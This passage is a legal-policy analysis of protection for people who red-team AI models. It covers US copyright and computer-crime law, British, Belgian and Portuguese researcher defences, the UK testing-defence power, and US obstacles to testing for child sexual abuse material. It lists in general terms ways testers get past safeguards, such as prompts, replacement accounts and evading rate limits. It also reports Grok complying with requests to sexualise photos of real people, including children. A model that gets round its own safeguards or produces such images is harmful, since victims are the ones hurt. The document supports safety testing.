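NTIA also proposed wording, most of it from the Hacking Policy Council. It would have required researchers to work in an environment designed to avoid harm, use their findings mainly to make the system more trustworthy, and not help anyone infringe copyright. Unlike the security exemption, it did not require a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission. NTIA left that condition out because most of the research took place on systems whose owners had not authorised it. The wording expressly gave no protection from the CFAA or any other law, so adopting it in full would have removed only one of the legal risks researchers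 faced.

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it in October 2024. Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable, but thought that the researchers' problems came from the companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. For example, an exemption would not have stopped a company from suspending a researcher's account. She suggested that Congress and other agencies might be better placed to act.

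The reasons for the refusal were more useful to researchers than the result. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office made clear that three common techniques do not violate section 1201 on their own:

- using prompts to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- getting around limits on how quickly an account can send requests.

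HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* welcomed the reduced legal risk but noted that researchers had not received all the protection they had asked for. That seems fair. A tester who receives a threatening letter about section 1201 can now cite the office that administers the exemptions. But the office's statement is an interpretation, not an exemption, and a judge could disagree with it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts have had to interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to an agency. The second technique also remains risky under the CFAA, for the reasons that Power Ventures lost its case.

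### What is still exposed

The clearest gap concerns research that requires breaking a real technical barrier, such as encryption. Suppose a researcher buys a phone containing an encrypted model that recognises faces in photographs, and wants to decrypt the model to study it. The temporary exemption probably applies if the aim is to find a security flaw. It does not apply if the researcher decrypts the same model to find out whether it makes more mistakes on people with darker skin, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks section 1201 probably still forbids this.

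*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that, according to the Copyright Office, another exemption, for academic text and data mining, allows researchers to break locks to compile training data for AI models. An academic at a nonprofit university may therefore be able to break the locks on thousands of e-books to train a model, but has no exemption for breaking the lock on a finished model to test it for bias.

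Even a new exemption might be hard to use. Temporary exemptions lift the ban on bypassing a digital lock, but separate rules restrict supplying others with tools or services for doing so. NTIA warned that most people who qualify for an exemption can use it only with someone else's help. A social scientist who studies discrimination may well not know how to decrypt a model, and a programmer who provided the tool or service could be breaking the law even though the scientist was not.

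The legal risk of testing for harmful content depends on the method. Someone who uses ordinary prompts to find out whether a chatbot will write abusive text or produce fake intimate images of adults is in a fairly good position under section 1201 and *Van Buren*. The risk increases if the test requires decryption or continues after the company has told the tester to stop. The laws on illegal images apply whatever the method.

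Few good-faith testers are likely to face charges under either statute. The legal threats that Longpre and colleagues described in 2024 arose from copyright disputes, not safety research. But a university's lawyers have to consider what a company could do as well as what it has done. They may find it easier to approve a project on software security than one on bias, because they can point to an exemption and a charging policy for security research.

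### The rulemaking that ends in 2027

The next set of temporary exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) set a deadline of 24 August 2026 for petitions. On 28 October, the Office announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full process again. The security research exemption should therefore remain in its current form, with the same gap for bias research.

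It is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI exemption. The Office received 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions and sorted them into ten classes. The six that Gayed names concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but one of the other four might involve AI research. If so, its supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first round of evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027 to respond, and supporters can reply until 22 March. If nobody petitioned for an AI exemption in time, a new one could take effect in October 2030 at the earliest.

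Researchers may reasonably have decided that applying for an exemption was not worth the effort. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, estimates that in the previous round, dozens of organisations spent thousands of hours writing thousands of pages to ask permission for things that were already lawful under copyright law. AI researchers would also have to explain what had changed since 2024, when the Office found that section 1201 did not apply to their most common methods. Their best case would probably concern encrypted models on people's own devices, where researchers would have to break an actual lock. NTIA also argues that a three-year cycle makes it difficult to respond to fast-moving technology. This problem is especially serious for AI because several generations of models can appear between one decision and the next.

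### What Congress could do

Only Congress could protect testers from both the CFAA and section 1201 at once. No pending bill appears to do so for good-faith AI testing in general, although several proposals have come close to addressing parts of the problem.

Aaron's Law, first introduced in Congress in 2013, would have amended the CFAA so that breaking a contract could not by itself make access unauthorised. It never passed, though the ruling in *Van Buren* has since had part of the same effect. Under the bill, getting past a technical barrier would still have been an offence, so prosecutors might have argued that a model's safeguards were such a barrier.

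The 2023 version of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have protected researchers from legal liability for automatically collecting data from large social media platforms, provided they followed privacy rules. This is closer to a true safe harbour because it covered lawsuits as well as prosecution. However, it dealt with research on social networks and would not have protected researchers who attacked a chatbot's safeguards. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report dangers at an AI company, but not outsiders who discover the same dangers by testing its products.

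A general safe harbour would help most if it covered civil claims and research outside security, neither of which the Justice Department's policy covers. Congress could apply NTIA's definition of trustworthiness research to both statutes, which would at least give bias researchers the same standing as security researchers. It would still have to decide whether to override state computer-crime laws and companies' terms of service. If it left those in place, a researcher with a complete defence under federal law could still face a state prosecution or a breach-of-contract claim.

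### Britain

Britain's equivalent of the CFAA, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, gives testers less reassurance. Section 1 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control it and lacks the consent of someone who is. The Act contains no defence for good-faith research. Prosecutors may consider a tester's motives when deciding whether a charge is in the public interest, and a judge may impose a lighter sentence because of them, but they do not make the access lawful.

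The Act is broad enough to cover AI models, since a model consists of programs and data on a computer. A customer who pays for a chatbot has consent to use it, but the Act requires consent to access "of the kind in question". A company could argue that its terms allow ordinary conversation but not attempts to defeat its safeguards. British courts are not bound by *Van Buren*, so they could give this argument more weight than an American court would. The customer might reply that the terms restrict what people may ask, not which data they may reach. Until a court decides the point, a cautious tester would want the company's permission.

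Security companies have been pressing for a change in the law through a campaign called CyberUp. It proposes a defence that would depend on the balance of harm and benefit, whether the person acted proportionately, what they intended and how competent they were. The government resisted an attempt in the House of Lords to add a defence to a data bill. But in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards.

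Such a defence would help people who find a way to steal data through a chatbot. But Jarvis described it as covering vulnerabilities, so it would probably leave British bias researchers with the same problem as American ones. Self-taught testers might also struggle to meet CyberUp's test of competence, even though someone can find a serious flaw in a chatbot without knowing how to code.

### Belgium and Portugal

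Belgium has gone further than either country. Since 2023 it has protected people who look for vulnerabilities in an organisation's systems without permission, and it revised the conditions in 2024. Researchers must not intend to cause harm and must do only what is necessary to confirm the flaw. They must send a first notice to both the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding it, and a fuller report within 72 hours. They may not publish the details without the centre's agreement. They also need prior consent to test some sensitive systems, such as those of the intelligence services.

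Portugal added a similar defence to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It covers people whose only aim is to find vulnerabilities they did not create and to improve security by reporting them. They may not seek any financial benefit beyond their normal professional pay. The law rules out certain methods, including overloading a service, installing malicious software and tricking staff into revealing information. Once the flaw is fixed, researchers have ten days to delete any data they obtained.

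The Belgian and Portuguese laws both provide a criminal-law defence for testing that the owner never approved, which American and British researchers lack. Neither law has special rules for AI, but a company's chatbot is part of its computer systems, so someone who used prompts to extract private records could probably rely on either one. It is less clear that they cover a jailbreak that produces only dangerous advice. European cybersecurity law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and its definition of a cyber threat includes events that harm a system's users or other people. A defence lawyer could argue that this covers a chatbot that helps with a poisoning, but Belgium and Portugal wrote their laws with computer break-ins in mind.

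The procedures also fit AI research badly. A Belgian researcher who finds an unlocked database knows at once there is something to report, and the owner can usually fix it quickly. Bias in a model tends to emerge only after someone has compared thousands of answers, so it is hard to say when the 24-hour reporting period would begin. Portugal's ten-day limit on keeping data is also a problem, because other scientists may need to see the model's answers to check the finding.

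## How does Britain authorise tests that would otherwise be crimes?

For tests that might produce illegal images, a British government minister picks the testers and regulations give them a defence. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides the power to create this technology testing defence, and section 112 lists the offences it can cover. Belgium and Portugal instead set conditions in law and protect any researcher who meets them.

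Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers a power, which they do not seem to have used. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of draft regulations before Parliament or of anyone holding an authorisation. A British tester who generates CSAM today therefore has no more protection than before the Act.

### Why ministers wanted the power

When the UK government announced the plan in November 2025, it cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed. The IWF had acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

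Each report refers to a webpage, which may contain one or more images. The number of individual AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the material became more extreme. Items in the most serious legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086, and images of children aged two or under rose from 5 to 92. IWF (2026) has since found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

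These figures show a serious problem, but not how much of it better testing would prevent, because they cover what offenders put online, not which models they used or whether those models had safeguards. Some offenders use models that they or others have modified for the purpose. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Stronger safeguards on a mainstream product would not stop someone who already has one of those models. Testing should help most with general-purpose image generators and chatbots, whose developers can still fix them.

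Ministers argued that the risk of prosecution was preventing those developers from finding out when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked. According to the Home Office's memorandum on the new power, the problem affected tests for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that public safety organisations faced the same risk.

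### Why the existing defences seemed too narrow

British law already had some defences. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, people who make an indecent image of a child are not guilty if they prove they needed to make it to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own defences for work within their official functions.

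A company that tests its own model could argue that it is preventing crime. The Home Office's memorandum does not explain why this argument would fail, but few companies would risk relying on it. The company would have to prove its case after a prosecutor had brought charges, and no official could promise beforehand that a court would agree. A prosecutor might argue that a check before a product launch is ordinary quality control rather than crime prevention, or that the company could have used lawful stand-ins for the illegal images.

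The defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies are more certain, but most testers cannot use them. A charity that helped Ofcom with an investigation might have some protection under Ofcom's defence, but that defence would not cover the charity if it tested a model on its own initiative or at a developer's request.

The 2026 Act also creates an offence that makes testing riskier. It prohibits making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator that someone has made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence covers online services as well as programs and files, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalent versions. The offence was not yet in force when the testing power took effect, because Parliament left the offence's start date to ministers.

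The factsheet says that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But an investigator who downloads one of these models to test what it can do would possess an illegal tool even before generating an image. The offence has its own defences for preventing crime and for work by Ofcom and the intelligence agencies. The testing defence would let other organisations get permission in advance.

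### The clause that section 111 replaced

The bill contained a narrower testing power before November 2025. Under clause 63, ministers could make regulations authorising tests to investigate child sexual abuse image generators. The Secretary of State or someone named in the regulations would carry out the tests, and the regulations could also allow related activities, such as keeping information.

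That would have helped an investigator examine a tool that offenders had built, but it was poorly suited to a developer who wanted to know whether an ordinary image generator could be misused. Naming testers in the regulations would also have been slow, since adding another organisation would have meant changing the regulations. The UK government wanted to be able to authorise new testers promptly, so that testing could continue without a gap when the people involved changed.

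The replacement also covers more kinds of harm. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson said it would extend to other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Testers could therefore examine text-only chatbots as well as image generators.

### Who decides what

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers create a defence for testers through regulations, but the Act itself contains no defence that a tester could use in court. Under section 252, both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations before ministers can make them. Members can normally only accept or reject such a draft, so they could not strengthen safeguards they thought too weak. Ministers must also consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice about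 matters within their powers. Hanson told the Lords that both wanted the defence to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

The Secretary of State then chooses the testers, without a vote in Parliament. The Home Office regards this as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The need to update technical conditions quickly is a fair reason not to put every detail before Parliament, but the arrangement gives the minister wide discretion. The Act does not specify what an applicant must prove, how long a decision may take or whether the government must publish the names of those it authorises.

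The Act allows the minister to authorise any "person", a word that normally includes companies and charities in British law. The government has mentioned AI developers, child protection charities such as the IWF, and officials in the Home Office or other departments. The Act does not exclude universities or individual researchers, although the government has mostly talked about organisations. It also does not require testers to be independent of the developer. The minister could authorise only developers, or could authorise a charity to test a model against its developer's wishes.

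The regulations may let the minister attach conditions to an authorisation and later change, suspend or withdraw it. They may also set fees to recover the cost of running the scheme, which the Home Office says would include checking that testers comply. When the Home Office explained the power, it had not decided whether to make breaches of conditions punishable with a fine, but it wanted the option in case an authorised tester seriously disregarded the safety conditions.

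### What counts as a test

Under section 111, a tester may investigate whether someone made or adapted a piece of technology to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used to create such material even though its developer never intended this. The second kind of inquiry covers everyday red teaming of commercial models. The section refers to "technology", so it is not limited to AI.

The Act also covers activities "in connection with" a test. This should include storing an image long enough to record the result, and retesting the model after the developer has changed it. It is less clear whether a developer could keep the images to train a filter that recognises similar ones. That might make the product safer, but it goes beyond finding out what the product can do. The regulations could address this explicitly.

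"Prohibited material" means anything that could give rise to one of the offences in section 112. For England and Wales, these include:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent images of children;
- possessing instructions for abusing children or, once an amendment takes effect, for creating abuse images;
- possessing extreme pornography;
- publishing obscene material;
- creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent.

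The ban on creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults took effect on 6 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026. The offence depends on a lack of consent, so testers can often avoid it by using photographs of adult volunteers, but they cannot avoid the offences covering images of children this way.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate lists, which differ slightly. For example, the Scottish list includes disclosing an intimate photograph, while the Northern Irish list has no offence specifically about intimate images of adults.

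### Offences missing from the list

The 2026 Act created several offences involving sexual images, but section 112 includes only some of them.

| New offence | On the testing list? | Other defences a tester might use |
|---|---|---|
| Making, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image generator | Yes | Preventing or investigating crime; work for Ofcom or the intelligence agencies |
| Possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation | Yes | A legitimate reason |
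| Making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images | No | Preventing or investigating crime; work for Ofcom or the intelligence agencies; reasonable steps to stop use without consent |
| Possessing or publishing pornographic images of sex between relatives | No | A legitimate reason |
| Possessing or publishing pornographic images of sexual activity with someone who is, or is pretending to be, under 16 | No | A legitimate reason |

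The most important omission is the offence of making or supplying tools for fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. It has been in force since 29 June 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on it. Someone who tries out an existing nudification app does not make or supply it, so the gap should not affect simple tests. But it could affect a researcher who modifies an ordinary image model to see how easily it becomes a nudification tool. That researcher would have to rely on the general defences, whereas a minister could authorise the equivalent experiment with a child sexual abuse image generator once there are regulations, because that offence is on the list.

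The two pornography offences missing from the list can apply to AI images that look real. A tester has a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason for having or publishing the images, but they cannot know in advance whether a court will accept that reason. The same defence applies to images of strangulation, which are on the list, so it does not explain why the other two offences are missing.

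The list also leaves out the Act's new offences of sharing a semen-defaced image and of taking or copying certain intimate photographs. Testing an AI model would seldom involve taking or copying real photographs. Ministers can add any of these offences through further regulations, again with the approval of both Houses.

### A charity applies

Suppose ministers have made the regulations, and a fictional child protection charity called Brightwater wants to test two image generators. One is a model anyone can download, and the other is a paid online service.

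Brightwater would apply to the Secretary of State, who has the power under the Act to authorise testers. The regulations or the minister would have to settle almost everything else about the application, including its form, the deadline for a decision and the evidence the charity must supply. The Act permits a fee but leaves open whether a small charity should pay less than a large AI company. It provides no right of appeal. If the minister refused, Brightwater could ask a court to review the decision, but the court would generally consider whether the minister had acted lawfully, not whether the charity would make a good tester.

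Suppose the minister authorises Brightwater for a year, on condition that only two named employees run the tests, that they run the downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection, and that they delete every illegal image within 30 days. The Act allows conditions like these but requires none of them. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards, including measures to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

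On the fourth day, the downloaded model produces an illegal image. Making and possessing it are both listed offences, so the regulations can give the employees a defence. Brightwater then wants to send the image to the developer to show what went wrong. The Act allows the regulations to cover this too, since distribution is a listed offence and the charity would be sending the image in connection with a test. But the developer's staff would then possess the image, and Brightwater's authorisation might not protect them. Unless the minister had also authorised the developer, the charity would be wise to send a written description instead.

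The operator of the online service, however, notices the prompts and suspends Brightwater's account, and the authorisation gives the charity no right to get it back. If Brightwater opened another account without permission, it could face a claim for breach of contract or an accusation of unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act, which is not on the testing list.

Later, one of the two employees copies some of the images to an ordinary laptop to finish a report at home, which breaks the condition on where the images may be kept. The regulations could let the minister suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and could make the breach punishable with a fine.

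The employee would be more worried about losing the defence. Copying an indecent image of a child can count as making one, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The Act allows regulations that protect testers only while they follow every condition, or that keep the defence and punish lesser breaches with a fine. Under the first approach, someone who deleted a file a day late could be prosecuted for a serious sexual offence, which might discourage careful organisations from applying. But if the defence survived every breach, a tester who deliberately took images home might face only a fine. It would make sense for the regulations to distinguish between these cases.

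Brightwater could be liable as well as the employee. Section 250 of the Act makes an organisation guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. If the person who copied the images ran the charity's testing programme, a prosecutor might be able to charge both.

If the minister withdrew the authorisation, Brightwater would still have illegal images on its computers. The regulations would need to give Brightwater a lawful way to delete them or hand them to the police, because the Act has no rule for material left over from a test.

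### Tests that gain nothing

Every offence on the list concerns sexual or obscene material, so the defence would not protect someone testing whether a model can write malicious software, help someone make a biological weapon or produce a terrorist manual. These testers may have defences under other laws, but a minister cannot use section 111 to give them permission in advance.

Section 112 lets ministers change the meaning of "relevant offence" without an obvious limit, so they might try to add computer misuse or terrorism offences to the list. A new Act would be safer, because the UK government justified the power as a way of keeping up with changes to the law on prohibited images, and the heading above section 111 refers to obscenity offences. Using the power to authorise hacking tests would go well beyond what Parliament intended.

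The defence also applies only to criminal charges in the United Kingdom. A British charity that worked with an American university could not extend its authorisation to its partner, and the United States has no equivalent scheme.

### Permission or duty?

Section 111 lets companies apply for permission to test their models but does not require them to test. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who had pressed for tougher rules on AI and child abuse since 2023, objected that this was "permission, not obligation". In March 2026, she proposed an amendment that would have required online services, including generative AI services, to assess the risk that people would use them to create child sexual abuse images.

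A company that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. Companies covered by the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on illegal online content, would have reported to Ofcom. Others would have reported to the National Crime Agency, which could have fined them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

Kidron argued that the image-generator offence leaves a gap because it covers only tools made or adapted for abuse, and offenders can also misuse ordinary products. She cited an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate that people had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create at least 23,000 sexualised images featuring children. Another independent peer, Lord Pannick, thought a legal duty would also help parents who wanted to sue the companies responsible.

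Hanson opposed the amendment for the government. He said it would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty, and that the police should spend their resources on protecting children and arresting offenders. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, supported the aim but worried that companies would assess themselves without a clear standard. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

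Davies had identified a real weakness in the amendment. A company might have been able to produce the required risk assessment without ever trying to make its model fail. But Parliament could have fixed that by setting a standard for the assessment, and Kidron had offered to redraft her proposal. Her stronger point was that a voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that already want to know about their models' weaknesses, since those that would rather not find out can decline to apply.

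A duty to run realistic tests would still need something like section 111, because the government could hardly require companies to generate images and then leave them open to prosecution for doing so. Creating the permission first is therefore sensible, as long as ministers use the power.

The government offered a different way to impose a duty. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, including risk assessment, to AI services. Kidron said officials had told her the policy would cover only chatbots, but the power Parliament approved covers any internet service that can generate AI content. It may not cover models that people download and run on their own computers.

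Ministers must report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards using that power, unless they produce draft regulations first. They have no such deadline for the testing defence. The Online Safety Act could therefore require an AI company to assess whether its model can generate CSAM before the company has a clear legal way to test it.

The government has also resisted a wider duty to test advanced AI. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls in December for a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. That is a serious concern because Britain relies on foreign models, but the government has accepted a similar risk over illegal content. Section 248 allows ministers to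 impose duties on AI services based abroad that have sufficient links to the United Kingdom.

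## Can US developers lawfully test for child sexual abuse material?

US developers can lawfully run some tests, such as checking how a model handles legal stand-ins for CSAM, but they risk breaking the law if they try to make it generate actual CSAM. No federal law gives them a defence comparable to the one British ministers can now create.

### Why a developer's own staff are at risk

A tester who prompts a model for CSAM is technically requesting its production, and then possesses whatever the model returns. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, explained this in an interview for Hendrix's *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (2026).

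Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, whatever the purpose. A tester could therefore commit an offence even if the safeguard works and the model produces no image.

The company could also be prosecuted, because Section 230, which generally shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not cover federal crimes. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that the authorities had not really enforced the law on knowingly hosting CSAM against companies, at least not publicly. A well-known developer that tests carefully may therefore be unlikely to face charges, but its employees would risk prison if that guess were wrong.

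Pfefferkorn and her colleague Shelby Grossman published a study of AI-generated CSAM in May 2025, according to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025). They interviewed 52 people, including platform staff, police officers, teachers, legislators and victims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary of the results, *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, says that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. Only some of the 52 could have known this first-hand, so the study is good evidence that fear of legal risk exists but cannot show how many tests it has prevented.

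Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, has the same difficulty. One of its senior engineers, David Rust-Smith, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM.

Lawful substitute tests only partly solve this problem. Thorn suggests treating a model that can draw both a child and a nude adult as capable of combining the two. A developer can test each ability separately without making anything illegal, but learns little about how often the model's safeguards would fail against a real offender, or whether a fix has worked.

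Developers cannot assume that filtering one concept out of the training data will stop a model from producing abuse material. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results from a harmless version of this experiment. Her team removed about 94% of the training images for a concept, such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

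### Images of children who do not exist

US law treats an image differently depending on whether it shows a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show minors. It reasoned that the government could prohibit CSAM because making it harms children, and that this justification did not apply if no child was involved. In 2003 Congress responded with section 1466A, which prohibits obscene images of minors in sexually explicit situations even if the minor does not exist.

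The Court did not rule on altered pictures of real children, which have been illegal under federal law for about 30 years. Pfefferkorn says the appeals courts that have considered them have generally denied them First Amendment protection, because the child in the picture still suffers.

| Image | Making it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a real child | Crime | Crime |
| Innocent picture of a real child, altered to look sexual | Crime | Crime |
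| Wholly synthetic and obscene | Crime under section 1466A | Protected speech, according to one federal appeals court |
| Wholly synthetic and not obscene | Protected speech | Protected speech |

The appeals court ruled on 25 August 2026 in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors accuse of using the image model Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children and sending some to a minor. The government conceded that the images did not show a real child. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the First Amendment protected Anderegg's possession of them at home. It relied on the 2002 decision and on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 case about obscene films in a private house. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion.

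This ruling gives a company's testers very little protection. It concerns only possession, and Anderegg still faces charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images. It also depends on the privacy of the home, which does not extend to an office or a company's servers. Someone who keeps such images at home for pleasure may therefore have a better constitutional defence to a possession charge than an employee who keeps them at work to fix a safeguard.

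Testers also cannot tell in advance which row of the table will apply. A model learns from pictures of real people, and its output may resemble one of them. Obscenity is just as hard to predict. An image is obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. That value must lie in the work itself, not in the reason someone made it, which weakens a tester's argument that a test result has scientific value.

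Outside researchers could be reported to the authorities even for images that the Constitution protects. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, predicted that platforms would report all AI-generated CSAM, whether or not it was protected speech. The law may also change again. Two of the three judges in Anderegg's case asked the Supreme Court for further guidance, and the child-protection group PACT wants the Court to revisit its 2002 decision (*Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, 2026).

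### A narrow safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law that lets technology companies red team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She argues mainly that offenders already try everything, while the people trying to stop them work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so a fault that testing could have found may reach many of them.

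Her model for the bill is the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep their reports of CSAM for a year. Her research had found that the previous retention period was too short for the police. The Act dealt with one practical problem, and it passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

In the meantime, the Justice Department could announce in a public "comfort letter" that it would not prosecute this kind of testing, much as it did for security research in 2022. That would be quicker than legislation and might persuade some companies to start testing. But a later administration could withdraw the letter as easily as it could withdraw the 2022 policy. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a government report that recommended more research on red teaming and noted the legal barriers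 to doing it for CSAM.

In 2024 several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI, committed to a set of principles from Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few companies discuss how they do this testing. Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts test its models for child sexual exploitation material, but Mithani found no public detail on their methods.

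### The Grok episode

The proposal attracted much more attention in January 2026, after users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real people, some of them children, to show them in bikinis or less. Reuters counted 102 such requests in ten minutes and found that Grok complied with about one in five. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, according to an extract on the Stanford CIS website from Pfefferkorn's New York Times article.

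In that article, published on 12 January, Pfefferkorn called on Congress to hold immediate hearings and start work on a safe harbour. Newser reports that she compared the situation to the years before 2022, when the government protected security researchers only after major attacks by Russian hackers.

The episode shows how much harm a badly protected image model can do, but it is not a very good example of the legal problem. Users were making simple requests in public. xAI could have tested Grok on photographs of consenting adults, found that it would undress people, and turned the feature off for everyone. Months earlier, people who trained the chatbot had told Business Insider that they had seen many requests for CSAM. A safe harbour would have helped xAI check its safeguards for children specifically, but the company already had plenty of reasons to act.

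*Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in a safer model. An exemption cannot make a company test its models or act on the results.

### Could companies hide behind it?

Pfefferkorn says that some people in Congress see a safe harbour as a favour to "Big Tech", which they would rather punish. Their objection is reasonable if the immunity is vague. A company facing charges over its product might claim that the images came from testing, or point to its protected tests as proof that it had been careful. It might also call ordinary product development "testing".

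A well-drafted law could avoid most of this by protecting the people who run a test while leaving the company fully liable for what its product does for customers. Testing might make it harder for a company to plead ignorance, because there would be records of what it knew before release, and that could deter some companies from testing. The Technology Coalition, an industry group, already warns that a higher number of harmful outputs may only reflect wider testing, not a more dangerous system.

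### Why Arkansas cannot solve the problem

Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, but it protects testers only from state prosecution. Federal criminal law also applies in Arkansas, and a state legislature cannot create a defence to a federal charge. A developer who meets every condition in the Arkansas law could therefore still be tried in federal court.

Companies cannot avoid federal law by keeping their testing inside one state. Section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, but the link can be slight. In Anderegg's case, the government planned to show that his computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Almost any test at an AI company would involve equipment or software with a similar history.

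State exceptions would still be useful alongside a federal one. A comfort letter from the Justice Department would leave testers exposed to state charges, which a law like Arkansas's addresses. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to create a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor" and to clarify when an attempt is a crime. Even if every state agreed, developers would still face federal law, which is stricter.

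### The Safe Cloud Storage Act

The Senate has shown that it is willing to protect companies that handle CSAM for a good purpose. On 20 May 2026, it passed the Safe Cloud Storage Act by unanimous consent. The bill would protect cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store CSAM as evidence for police and prosecutors. The House received the bill on 21 May, and it was still pending there in June, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

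According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), a company would qualify as an "approved vendor" only if a law enforcement agency had hired it. It would have to encrypt the material, let as few employees as possible see it, undergo a yearly audit, tell the Justice Department about its contracts and normally keep the data in the United States. The company would lose its protection if it was negligent or reckless, or deliberately misused the material.

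Much of this bill would suit a testing law. It grants immunity only to companies that take security measures an auditor can check, which addresses the fear that they would use immunity as a shield. It also has sponsors from both parties, which suggests that lawmakers can protect a company without appearing to reward it.

The comparison is limited, though, because a cloud company stores existing images at the request of an agency that needs them for a case, while a developer would be creating new ones on its own initiative. Congress would need to decide who should approve the developer, since no police force would be hiring it. It would also need to reconsider how the law treats negligence, because testers who lost all protection after one careless mistake might decide that the law was not worth relying on.

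### A duty to test without protection

No federal bill from 2026 appears to protect people who test models for CSAM, and one would make the lack of protection more pressing. The *SAFE KIDS Act*, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced, would require AI chatbot providers to pay for a yearly independent audit of child safety. Auditors would have to examine a chatbot's actual outputs and follow red-teaming standards set by the Federal Trade Commission.

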